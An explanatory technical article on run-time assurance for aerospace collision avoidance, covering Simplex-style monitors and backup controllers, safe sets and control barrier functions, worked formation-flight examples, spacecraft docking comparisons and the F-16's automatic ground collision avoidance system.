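# Run-time assurance for aerospace collision avoidance: how its requirements are found, formalised and checked

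## What is run-time assurance, and why use it?

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a way to keep a vehicle safe under a controller that nobody has fully verified. A second, simpler system monitors the vehicle and overrides the controller when its commands would lead to an accident. The controller can be a neural network, conventional software too complex to analyse completely, or a human pilot. Aerospace engineers use RTA to prevent collisions with the ground, between aircraft and between spacecraft. Automatic emergency braking in cars works on the same principle.

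Run-time assurance (RTA) checks a controller's safety during operation, whereas traditional methods check it before release, by analysis and testing. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) defines RTA as the ability to ensure safe operation of a system that contains parts too unreliable, or too little verified, for current certification standards. The study attributes this ability to a fallback that reliably detects a problem and switches to something safe, possibly with reduced performance.

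### One control cycle

The basic design has four parts: a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch. For example, a neural network might fly a wingman in formation with a lead aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), gives the example rule that the two aircraft must never come within 30 metres of each other. The flight computer repeats the same steps at a fixed rate.

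1. Sensors and a data link supply the current state $x$: the positions and velocities of both aircraft.
2. The primary controller, here the neural network, turns the state into a desired command $u_{\text{des}}$, for example a change of pitch, roll or speed. It selects this command to do the job well, which in this case means joining the formation quickly and holding position.
3. The backup controller computes its own command $u_{\text{b}}$ from the same state. Its only job is to keep the aircraft clear of the lead, and it may do nothing more elaborate than turn away at a set rate.
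4. The monitor checks whether the desired command would leave the wingman somewhere from which the backup controller could still keep it clear.
5. The switch sends one of the two commands to the aircraft's control surfaces. The aircraft moves, the sensors measure the new state, and the cycle starts again.

In symbols, the command that reaches the aircraft is

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the monitor's check passes} \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

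A monitor that checked only the present distance would act too late. At 31 metres the wingman still obeys the rule, but if it is closing fast enough, no turn or climb will prevent a violation. The monitor therefore has to check whether the wingman is in the set of states from which it can still avoid a violation. Some designs adjust the desired command slightly instead of replacing it.

The formula does not depend on how the primary controller produced $u_{\text{des}}$, so the check is the same for a neural network of any depth and for a human pilot.

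In practice, each cycle must also allow for delay and missing data. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed flight test of such a wingman. Its requirements include that the RTA system and the switch share a clock, that the RTA computation finish within part of the time allotted to each cycle, and that the RTA system use the network's last command if no new one arrives.

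Designs also differ in what happens after a takeover. In some, a simpler controller does all the remaining work, at lower performance. Collision avoidance normally uses a backup controller that performs one escape manoeuvre and hands back control as soon as it can.

### How it differs from a warning

A warning system also has a monitor, but it leaves the action to the pilot. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident over the Arizona desert that shows the weakness of this arrangement. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" just before the jet passed 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student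 three times to recover. As he made the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS is an RTA system that the Air Force had begun fitting to the F-16 in 2014.

All of those warnings needed a conscious pilot, but when the primary controller is software there may be no pilot. Clark and colleagues discuss Google's self-driving car of the time, which Californian law required to carry a human driver who could intervene. They conclude that a car without that driver would need a certified mechanism in the driver's place.

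A false warning briefly distracts the pilot, but an RTA system that takes over unnecessarily moves the aircraft against the pilot's intention, possibly at a bad moment. An RTA system therefore needs careful requirements about when not to intervene, as well as when to intervene.

### Requirements and the evidence for them

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, or must never do. Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language: "The wingman shall never come within 30 metres of the lead aircraft." A formal specification puts the same demand into a language with an exact mathematical meaning, so that software can analyse it. With $(x_L, y_L)$ as the position of the lead and $(x_W, y_W)$ as that of the wingman, the rule becomes

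$$\sqrt{(x_L - x_W)^2 + (y_L - y_W)^2} - 30 \geq 0 \quad \text{at all times.}$$

The formula specifies details that the sentence leaves open. It measures only horizontal distance, which is right if the two aircraft fly at the same altitude but wrong otherwise. It measures between two points, so a designer concerned with the gap between wingtips has to account for the wingspans. It allows a distance of exactly 30 metres. Anyone who intended something different can see the mismatch by reading the formula. Writing specifications this way is slow, though, and the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues quotes a judgement that specification is "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems.

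Four words for that checking sound alike and mean different things. The definitions below follow the same tutorial.

- Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Did we build the system right?
- Validation assesses whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it. Did we build the right system?
- Assurance is justified confidence that the system works as intended, resting on evidence from its development.
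- Certification determines whether the system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its class.

Suppose engineers prove that the wingman's monitor and backup controller always preserve the 30-metre separation. They have then verified this requirement. But if the lead's jet wash can throw an aircraft out of control at 40 metres, the system still fails validation because the requirement was wrong. Most of the difficulty with RTA comes from this gap between the written requirements, which a proof covers, and the conditions in which the aircraft actually flies.

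### Why testing cannot clear a learned controller

Flight testing alone, without run-time assurance, is a hard way to establish trust in a neural network because of the safety standard the network would have to meet. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration puts at $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion flight hours.

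The most common reliability model, set out in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* lecture slides, assumes a constant failure rate $\lambda$, so the probability of flying $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $\lambda$, testers must fly without a failure for long enough that a controller failing at exactly that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. That means $e^{-\lambda t} \leq 0.05$, or $t \geq 3/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 10^{-9}$ per hour, this is about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night some 340 years.

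Published estimates support this, although one needs correcting. In their wingman analysis, Hobbs and colleagues write that an autonomous controller may need hundreds of billions of hours of testing. They cite a study of cars, *Driving to Safety*, which Kalra and Paddock wrote for the research organisation RAND and which gives its figures in miles. Kalra and Paddock found that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. At an average of 50 miles an hour, a hundred billion miles take two billion hours, so the figure in hours is about fifty times too large. It also applies a result about road traffic to aircraft. The conclusion still holds, because even two billion hours of testing is out of reach.

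The difficulty is that the safer an activity already is, the longer the test must be, as the car figures show. Fortune (2016), reporting on the RAND study, gives 32,028 deaths on American roads in 2013 over roughly 3 trillion miles driven, or about one death for every 94 million miles. By the rule above, a test fleet would need to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

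It is fair to object that the RAND reasoning assumes no prior confidence in a vehicle's safety and so ignores everything learned during design. Nobody puts a vehicle on the road or in the air without some reason to think it safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a system-safety mailing list, describes work that adds evidence from test mileage to the confidence developers already had. It presents this approach as more realistic than RAND's, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

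Engineers rarely start with much confidence in a learned controller. They can trace each line of conventional flight software to a requirement, but they can't do this with the weights of a neural network. Researchers have produced tools that prove properties of some networks, but Hobbs and colleagues report in their tutorial that the complexity of such systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. Retraining also produces a different controller, so hours flown with the old one count for less. Clark and colleagues call exhaustive testing before release an "impossible task" for software that adapts or has a nearly infinite number of states.

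### From Simplex to run-time assurance

The idea of guarding a complex component with a simple one predates the current interest in neural networks. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and its use in aerospace to Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Sha proposed protecting a high-performance control subsystem with a high-assurance one and switching between them.

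Sha illustrated the principle with a sorting program. A new, untrusted routine sorts a list, and a check tests the result. If the result is wrong, a slow, formally verified routine sorts the list instead. The user therefore always gets a correctly sorted list, and the verified routine sets the minimum performance. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, described Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

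The scheme is harder to apply to aircraft because a collision can't be undone, whereas a computer can discard a badly sorted list and start again. The check must therefore come early enough for the backup controller to prevent the collision.

The phrase "run time assurance" (RTA) came from industry. Clark and colleagues credit the original concept to Barron Associates, an engineering firm, and Lockheed Martin, and say that RTA was identified as a key technology as early as 2002. The two companies wanted to put advanced flight control functions into service. Their approach closely resembled Simplex in that it predicted when the advanced controller would cross a boundary, early enough to switch safely to a simpler one.

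The 2013 study for the Air Force widened the scope to cyber-physical systems in general, meaning computers that use sensors and actuators to interact with the physical world. Its examples include unmanned aircraft, power grids and medical devices that adapt to the patient. It examined which algorithms can guarantee safe bounds, how to run them fast enough to switch in time, how to keep the added software from disrupting the timing of the rest of the system, and how modelling and simulation could speed up development. The study found that autonomous vehicles still lacked a common framework that engineers could implement. The first industry standard, ASTM F3269, followed in 2017.

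### What has to be proved instead

Engineers who use RTA must prove that the monitor, the backup controller and the switch are safe, instead of trying to prove that the primary controller is. Clark and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of analysis and testing to the part that is easier to prove.

Run-time assurance is attractive because the check on the primary controller's commands stays the same as the controller improves. A better controller is usually more complicated, but engineers can install a new version of the network without verifying the monitor again. The backup controller only has to get the vehicle out of danger, not fly the mission, and a short list of simple manoeuvres is far easier to analyse than a network that can fly formation.

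Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the protecting components must still reach the assurance level that the primary controller's function would have required. If a failure of that function could destroy the aircraft, the monitor must meet the most demanding level. The requirements also matter more, because they now define what "safe" means for the whole vehicle. The wingman analysis by Hobbs and colleagues shows how a requirement can be missed. A pilot might turn the RTA system off, let the wingman drift inside the minimum distance, and turn the system on again too late to prevent a violation. The remedy was to require the pilot's interface to check the separation and alert the pilot before the system goes back on, a need that even a flawless proof about the monitor would not have revealed.

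RTA still needs a reasonably reliable primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues, who develop RTA, write in the tutorial that it is meant to increase confidence in safety and does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller. The accident rate is roughly the rate at which the primary controller needs rescuing multiplied by the probability that a rescue fails. Suppose, for illustration, that one rescue in 100,000 fails. A primary controller that needs rescuing every hour then causes an accident every 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times more often than the one-in-a-billion standard allows. To meet the standard, the controller could need rescuing no more than once in 10,000 hours.

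A test programme can reach that second figure. By the earlier rule, 30,000 flight hours without a rescue would support it, whereas the network alone would need three billion. The multiplication assumes that rescues are no more likely to fail when the primary controller goes wrong than at other times. A faulty position sensor that feeds both the primary controller and the rescue system breaks that assumption.

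RTA also adds cost, parts that can fail, evidence to produce for certification and new openings for cyber attacks. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against it where a simple controller would meet the design requirements or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively.

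## How does the system decide when and how to take over?

The monitor has to act well before the aircraft violates the requirement "never closer than 30 metres", because an aircraft 31 metres from its lead may already be closing too fast to stay outside that limit. Engineers therefore work out how much room the backup controller needs at each combination of distance and speed, and base the takeover rule on that. They also have to choose how the monitor checks for that room in flight, whether the system replaces the primary controller's command or only adjusts it, and when to give control back.

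In a simplified example of formation flight, a follower flies straight towards a leader that holds a constant speed. The gap between them, $d$ metres, shrinks at the closing speed $v$, which starts at 20 m/s. The follower can accelerate or brake at up to $a = 2$ m/s² and must keep $d \geq 30$.

### From a distance limit to a safe set

The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety limit, which here means any state with a gap of at least 30 metres, whatever the speed. Suppose the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. From a closing speed of 20 m/s, the follower needs $20^2/(2 \times 2) = 100$ metres to match the leader's speed. If it starts braking at 31 metres, it passes the 30-metre limit at 19.9 m/s and hits the leader at 16.6 m/s, even though it started inside the constraint set.

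To stop closing exactly at the limit, the backup controller must start braking at $30 + 100 = 130$ metres. At a closing speed of 10 m/s it could wait until 55 metres, and at 30 m/s it would have to start at 255. A usable rule therefore combines distance and speed:

$$h(d, v) = d - 30 - \frac{v^2}{2a} \quad \text{for } v > 0.$$

The value of $h$ is the room, in metres, that would be left after full braking. If $h$ is negative, a violation is certain, even if the gap is still well above 30 metres. When the follower is not closing ($v \leq 0$), it needs no braking distance and $h$ is $d - 30$.

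In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues analyse the same problem for a spacecraft approaching an obstacle, and define the general concepts behind it:

- A set of states is *forward invariant* under a given controller if a vehicle that starts in the set never leaves it.
- A set is *control invariant* if at least one controller, within the physical limits of the vehicle, makes it forward invariant.
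- A *safe set* is a forward invariant part of the constraint set.
- The *viability kernel* is the largest control invariant part of the constraint set. From any state outside it, no controller can prevent a violation.

The states with $h \geq 0$ are forward invariant under full braking. The gap and the braking distance both shrink at rate $v$, and their effects on $h$ cancel, so $h$ stays constant until the follower stops closing and can't become negative. Nagumo's theorem generalises this check. Under mild technical conditions, a set defined by $h \geq 0$ is forward invariant if $h$ never decreases at the edge of the set, where $h = 0$.

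Because 2 m/s² is the hardest the follower can brake, the states with $h \geq 0$ also form the viability kernel. A gentler backup controller has a smaller safe set. One that braked at only 1 m/s² would need 200 metres to stop closing from 20 m/s, so the monitor would have to intervene at 230 metres. Between 130 and 230 metres, the follower could still avoid a violation, but only by braking harder than that controller does. A safe set that is too small causes nuisance activations and keeps the primary controller out of states in which it could have flown safely, though it doesn't endanger anyone.

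### Allowing for delay

The 130-metre figure assumes that braking starts at once. In practice the system needs time to detect the problem, switch and move the control surfaces. Suppose this takes 0.5 seconds, and that the primary controller accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout. The follower covers $20 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 10.25$ metres in that time and reaches 21 m/s. The takeover threshold becomes

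$$30 + 10.25 + \frac{21^2}{2 \times 2} = 150.5 \text{ metres.}$$

Half of the extra 20.5 metres is the distance flown during the delay, and the rest is the longer braking distance from the higher speed. If the primary controller could be trusted to hold its speed, 140 metres would be enough, but the design is meant to avoid relying on that controller.

A digital monitor adds a delay because it makes a decision only once per cycle. To account for this, the switching algorithm in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues predicts the state the vehicle would reach one cycle later under the desired command, and accepts the command only if that state is in the safe set. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the follower's monitor would reject a command to accelerate fully at any distance below 134 metres. A monitor that tested only the present state would accept the command at 131 metres, but one cycle later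 the follower would be 129 metres away, closing at 20.2 m/s, and would need 132 metres.

Some designs ignore the particular command and assume the worst possible one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the safe set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a cycle lasts. For the follower, $h$ can fall by at most about $2v$, or 40 metres per second, so a 0.1-second cycle needs a margin of 4 metres. This gives nearly the same threshold as the prediction. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, is more cautious. Its decision module switches to the safe controller if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe states within two decision periods, so that one period is left when the module next runs. For the follower, that moves the threshold to about 138 metres.

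### Computing the safe set beforehand or simulating the escape

An explicit monitor uses a safe set that engineers work out before the flight. The onboard computer only has to evaluate a formula such as $h(d, v)$ and check its sign, which takes almost no time.

Finding the set is the hard part. The follower's formula is simple because the follower moves in a straight line and has only two state variables. Two aircraft manoeuvring at the same altitude need eight, for their positions and velocities. Engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always falls under the backup controller. The vehicle then can't leave a region where that quantity is below a given level. Engineers can also solve equations for the edge of the set numerically. Hobbs and colleagues report that these methods generally scale badly to complex systems, and that the sets they produce may be much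 smaller than the largest possible one.

An implicit monitor has no such formula. In each cycle it simulates the backup manoeuvre from the state that the desired command would lead to. Let $\phi_b(t; x)$ be the state that the vehicle reaches $t$ seconds after the backup controller takes over in state $x$. The monitor accepts $x$ if

$$\phi_b(t; x) \in C_A \ \text{ for all } 0 \leq t \leq T, \quad \text{and} \quad \phi_b(T; x) \in C_b.$$

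Here $C_A$ is the constraint set, and $C_b$ is a backup set, a small region in which the vehicle can remain safely for as long as necessary. For example, an aeroplane can fly a loiter circle, and a spacecraft can coast around its target on a closed orbit without using fuel. For the follower, the backup set contains the states in which it is at least 30 metres away and no longer closing.

The condition on the final state is essential. Suppose the monitor simulates only 5 seconds of braking, starting from a gap of 110 metres. The simulated follower ends up 35 metres from the leader without having broken the limit. But it is still closing at 10 m/s and needs another 25 metres to stop closing, when it has only 5 metres before it breaks the limit. Without the final condition, the monitor would approve a state from which a violation is certain. Braking from 20 m/s takes 10 seconds, so the simulation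 has to run at least that long.

Implicit monitoring suits vehicles whose safe set is too complicated to compute in advance. It is also easier to adapt, since engineers only have to update the simulation when the vehicle or its surroundings change. However, the flight computer has much more to calculate, and predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. The simulation also tests the trajectory only at separate points, so it could miss a brief violation between them unless the designers space the points closely or add a margin.

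Many designs combine a backup set that engineers establish beforehand with a simulation of the manoeuvre that reaches it. The larger the set, the shorter the simulation needed. A monitor can also simulate several manoeuvres and leave the primary controller in command as long as at least one of them works. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), which protects aircraft from each other, considers nine. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular rule for such systems, which is to start the last available manoeuvre just before it is too late.

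With simulation, the system can even use an unverified backup controller. The controller proposes escape trajectories, and a verified check accepts or rejects each one. If the controller fails to find a new trajectory in a given cycle, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed the check until it reaches the backup set. The safety argument depends on the check, the stored trajectory and the backup set. Other engineers prefer a simple backup controller that they can verify directly, and Hobbs and colleagues note that both approaches can provide formal guarantees.

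### Replacing the command or adjusting it

In a switching design, the backup controller's command completely replaces the primary controller's. At the threshold, the follower goes from full acceleration to full braking within one cycle. A filtering design changes the desired command only as much as safety requires, so it starts earlier and acts more gently.

Most filters rely on a control barrier function. This is a function such as $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and for which an available command can always satisfy the condition

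$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha h.$$

The dot means the rate of change over time, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. (More general versions replace $\alpha h$ with an increasing function of $h$.) With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the margin $h$ may shrink no faster than half its present value per second. This limit tightens as the margin gets smaller, and at $h = 0$ the margin must not shrink at all. The condition extends Nagumo's condition into the interior of the set so that the filter has time to act.

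For the follower, let $u$ be the closing acceleration, with positive values for speeding up and negative values for braking. The gap changes at rate $-v$ and the closing speed at rate $u$. If we ignore delay, it follows that

$$\dot{h} = -v - \frac{v u}{a}.$$

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for $u$ gives, for $v > 0$,

$$u \leq a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At a closing speed of 20 m/s and with $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the filter permits the following:

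| Gap (m) | Margin $h$ (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 80 | +2 |
| 180 | 50 | +0.5 |
| 170 | 40 | 0 |
| 150 | 20 | −1 |
| 130 | 0 | −2 |

If the primary controller commands full acceleration, the filter passes the command unchanged until the gap shrinks to 210 metres, then reduces it. Below 170 metres the follower has to brake, gently at first. A switching design with the same safe set would not intervene until the gap reached about 134 metres, and would then brake fully.

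A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter behave more like a switch. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the filter would first reduce full acceleration at 150 metres and first require braking at 140 metres. This gives the primary controller more freedom but makes the intervention more abrupt.

With a single command, the filter picks the lower of the desired acceleration and the limit. With several commands and safety limits, it solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the desired one. If the vehicle's equations have the right form, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

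The gap alone, $d - 30$, would not work as $h$ because its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain the acceleration, so the barrier condition would not restrict the command. Including the braking distance in $h$ solves this for the follower, and researchers have developed extended barrier functions for other cases. The braking distance also ensures that a permitted command exists everywhere in the safe set, because the limit never falls below −2 m/s² while $h \geq 0$. If a gust pushed the follower to 125 metres, the formula would require harder braking than the follower can achieve, and the optimisation would have no solution.

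Filters therefore often keep a backup controller. Llanes and Coogan, in *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, describe such a filter for small drones, which also uses implicit monitoring. In each cycle, the onboard computer simulates a backup manoeuvre that slows the drone and brings it back to where the manoeuvre began. To allow for disturbances, the simulation produces a box of possible states instead of a single path. The filter then looks for the smallest change to the desired command that still lets the drone reach its backup set. If no such change exists, the backup controller takes over. Llanes and Coogan demonstrated the filter on a 700-gram quadrotor whose primary controller tried to fly a circle with an obstacle in the way. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) deals with control barrier functions on a much larger aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, which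 is a modified F-16.

Blending is another way to avoid an abrupt switch. The system sends a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and gives the backup controller more weight as the limit approaches. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that opposing commands can cancel each other. If the follower's primary controller commands +2 m/s² and its backup controller −2 m/s², equal weights produce zero, and the follower keeps closing at 20 m/s. A safe weighting has to favour the backup controller early, which gives up some of the primary controller's performance.

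### The four combinations in a docking simulation

Either kind of monitoring can work with either kind of intervention. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, simulated all four combinations on one task, in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft with 1 newton of thrust along each axis approached a passive one in a circular orbit. It started 9.85 kilometres away at 0.866 m/s. Its speed had to stay below a limit that fell as it got closer, down to 0.2 m/s at docking, and could never exceed 10 m/s along any axis. The primary controller was aggressive and ignored these limits. The simulation ran in one-second steps, and the implicit designs looked 5 seconds ahead.

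| Combination | Relative computing time | Behaviour near the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Explicit filtering | 3.25 | Intervened earlier and never touched the limit |
| Implicit switching | 11.31 | Switched rapidly between the controllers |
| Implicit filtering | 13.33 | Looked identical to explicit filtering |

The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest design. Dunlap and colleagues report that all four designs kept the spacecraft safe. They recommend explicit monitoring wherever engineers can define the safe set, switching when computing power is limited, and filtering for physical tests and operational use if the computer can run it.

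The simulated look-ahead takes most of the computing time. Moving from explicit to implicit monitoring made the switching design about eleven times slower and the filtering design about four times slower. Using filtering instead of switching more than tripled the computing time of the explicit design but added only 18 per cent to that of the implicit one. If a design already has to simulate the backup manoeuvre, filtering can therefore make the intervention smoother with little extra computing time.

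The behaviour of the two switching designs is harder to interpret because they used different backup controllers. The explicit design's backup controller set the speed exactly at the limit. The implicit design's backup controller steered towards a parking orbit, so it pulled the spacecraft away from the limit and the primary controller pushed it back. This difference, rather than implicit monitoring itself, may have caused the rapid switching. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues supports that reading. They tried the same four combinations on a vehicle moving in a straight line, with full braking as the backup in both switching designs, and the two designs behaved almost identically.

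The docking task was also unusually favourable to explicit monitoring. Its main rule already tied speed to distance, as the follower's $h$ does, and Dunlap and colleagues concluded that the constraint set was itself a safe set. However, their proof compares a thrust of 1 newton with a required acceleration and leaves out the spacecraft's mass. The worst case in the proof, an approach at 41 m/s from 10 kilometres away, requires about 0.29 m/s², while 1 newton gives a 12-kilogram spacecraft only 0.083 m/s². The separate speed cap of 10 m/s per axis excludes that case, so the conclusion may well be correct, but it needs a different argument.

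Engineers also need to know the worst-case computing time, not just the average, because a flight computer must finish on time even in its slowest cycle. Jäger and colleagues measured both for their switching design on a wheeled robot. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, nearly 150 times as long. Even the slowest decision used less than a tenth of the control period, because the design looks up safe sets computed beforehand. They argue that a limit on computing time is much harder to guarantee for designs that simulate or optimise during operation, especially when the vehicle's equations do not lead to a quadratic program.

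### Handing control back

Once the backup controller has removed the danger, the system has to decide when the primary controller may resume. If the follower brakes from 130 metres, it ends up 30 metres from the leader with no closing speed and no margin. If the primary controller resumed there and commanded acceleration, the system would refuse its first command. The backup controller therefore has to open the gap before it hands over. If it hands over at 31 metres with zero closing speed, and the primary controller applies full acceleration, the backup controller has to take over again after 0.7 seconds. With a handover at 60 metres, the next takeover comes after 3.9 seconds.

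In the simplest design, called unlatched, the primary controller resumes as soon as the condition that triggered the takeover ends. This can cause chattering, in which control switches rapidly back and forth. Suppose the designers of the follower allow for the leader braking at 1 m/s². The monitor then assumes only 1 m/s² of effective braking and intervenes at around 230 metres. If the leader holds its speed, full braking is more effective than the monitor assumes. Each 0.1-second cycle of braking adds about 2 metres to the margin, and each cycle of full acceleration removes about 6. The follower brakes for roughly three cycles, accelerates for one and starts again, so its command reverses about five times a second.

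The gap stays safe throughout, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such switching can wear out actuators, interrupt onboard components and make the ride unpleasant for passengers.

One remedy is to make the primary controller wait before resuming control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) return control only if a minimum time has passed since the takeover and the primary controller's next command would keep the robot in its safe region. They point out that switching too quickly between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each is stable by itself. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023), the data-driven controller instead resumes once the risk has stayed acceptable for a set number of seconds.

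A fixed waiting time may be longer than necessary after a mild intervention. Other designs use hysteresis, which means they require a larger margin to hand control back than to take it over. *SOTER* defines a stricter set of "safer" states inside the safe ones and returns control only there. The 2026 design by Jäger and colleagues drops the minimum time and returns control when the robot is well inside a smaller region around its intended path. The rule in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses the current margin and how fast it is changing to predict whether another takeover is likely, and returns control to the primary controller if one is unlikely for a chosen number of time steps.

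That rule is only an estimate, which is acceptable because the monitor checks the primary controller again as soon as it resumes. Returning control too early leads to another takeover rather than a collision, provided that the takeover check is sound. A stricter rule could guarantee that no takeover follows within the chosen time, but it might leave the backup controller in command too long. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a later version of that framework, likewise treats the return of control as a way to limit the loss of performance.

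Filters need no separate rule for handing back control, since the limit on the command relaxes as the margin grows. Sources disagree about whether they also avoid chattering. Hobbs and colleagues write that a filter's smoothly varying output eliminates the problem. Jäger and colleagues (2026) object that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly.

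The follower's formula suggests that both can be right. An error of one metre in the measured gap changes the permitted acceleration by $a\alpha/v$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the change is 0.05 m/s² at a closing speed of 20 m/s, but 2 m/s² at 0.5 m/s, which is half the range between full braking and full acceleration. A filter that works smoothly at high speed could therefore jerk the aircraft during the last, slow part of the approach if its distance sensor is noisy.

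A latched design stays with the backup controller until a separate release condition is met. The condition may be that the vehicle has reached a certain state, that a fixed time has passed, or that a person has investigated the problem and returned control. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, latches briefly, continuing its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

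Dunlap and colleagues propose combining unlatched and latched systems in stages. Plan A is the primary controller. Plan B is an unlatched system that may intervene often and briefly, like the four in their simulation. If Plan B is insufficient, if a fault undermines it or if an operator wants to investigate odd behaviour, Plan C switches to the backup controller and stays with it until a specified condition holds. For a spacecraft, this could mean waiting in a parking orbit. Plan D is also latched and is used only to prevent the loss of the vehicle, for example by pointing the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at the Earth. Latching makes sense after a fault because the monitor may rely on the failed part to determine whether the danger has passed.

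## What requirements came out of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops an F-16 from flying into the ground when its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. The pilot is the primary controller, and an autopilot with a single escape manoeuvre is the backup. An implicit monitor simulates the escape manoeuvre over a stored terrain map and switches to the autopilot when the simulated path would no longer clear the ground. Engineers and test pilots worked on the system for more than twenty years before the Air Force adopted it, and arrived at three ranked requirements, of which preventing collisions has the lowest priority.

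### From terrain map to pull-up

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out the design that NASA and the Air Force were about to flight-test. The onboard computer works through these steps:

1. The aircraft's existing sensors supply its position and motion. Auto GCAS needs no sensors of its own.
2. The computer scans a digital map of ground heights in a fan or circle around the expected path. It groups the heights by distance and keeps the highest in each group, which gives a simple two-dimensional profile. A hill beside the path therefore counts as if it were straight ahead.
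3. The computer predicts the recovery in three phases: a short delay in which the aircraft continues its present motion, the automatic manoeuvre, and a straight climb. The prediction allows for the aircraft's mass, its available thrust and what it is carrying.
4. The computer compares the predicted path with the terrain profile and allows for errors in both. If the path no longer clears the terrain, and the data pass an integrity check, it requests a recovery.
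5. The flight controls roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre.
6. The system returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The rescue of the unconscious student pilot shows how quickly all this has to happen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates the rescue to 5 May 2016. The F-16 was falling at an average of over 900 feet a second. Hobbs and colleagues report that it passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet as the instructor made his three radio calls. At that average rate, about four seconds separated the first call from the third, when Auto GCAS took over.

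Shapiro's Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery* says the jet descended to under 4,400 feet, whereas Hobbs and colleagues put the recovery at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Both can be right if Shapiro measures from sea level and the desert there is at about 1,400 feet or higher. In that case, the recovery itself took roughly 4,000 feet of altitude. The student also contributed to the recovery by regaining consciousness partway through and pulling harder, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The instructor could not tell at the time whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft, and found out only from the recording of the cockpit display.

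### Three requirements, with collisions last

Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority. Shapiro's article adds the Air Force's explanation of what each one means in flight.

| Priority | Developers' wording | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Do No Harm" | Causing a loss of control, exceeding the limits of aircraft or pilot, or creating a new danger |
| 2 | "Do Not Impede the Pilot from Performing Mission Operations" | Intervening in low flying, ground attack, air combat or close formation when no ground collision is imminent |
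| 3 | "Prevent Collisions" | Failing to recover an endangered aircraft when the first two requirements permit it |

Later accounts and another of Skoog's slides shorten the second requirement to "Do Not Interfere". Skoog presents the order of the requirements as a finding of an earlier test programme on a modified F-16. That programme involved more than 40 evaluation pilots and over 2,500 automatic recoveries.

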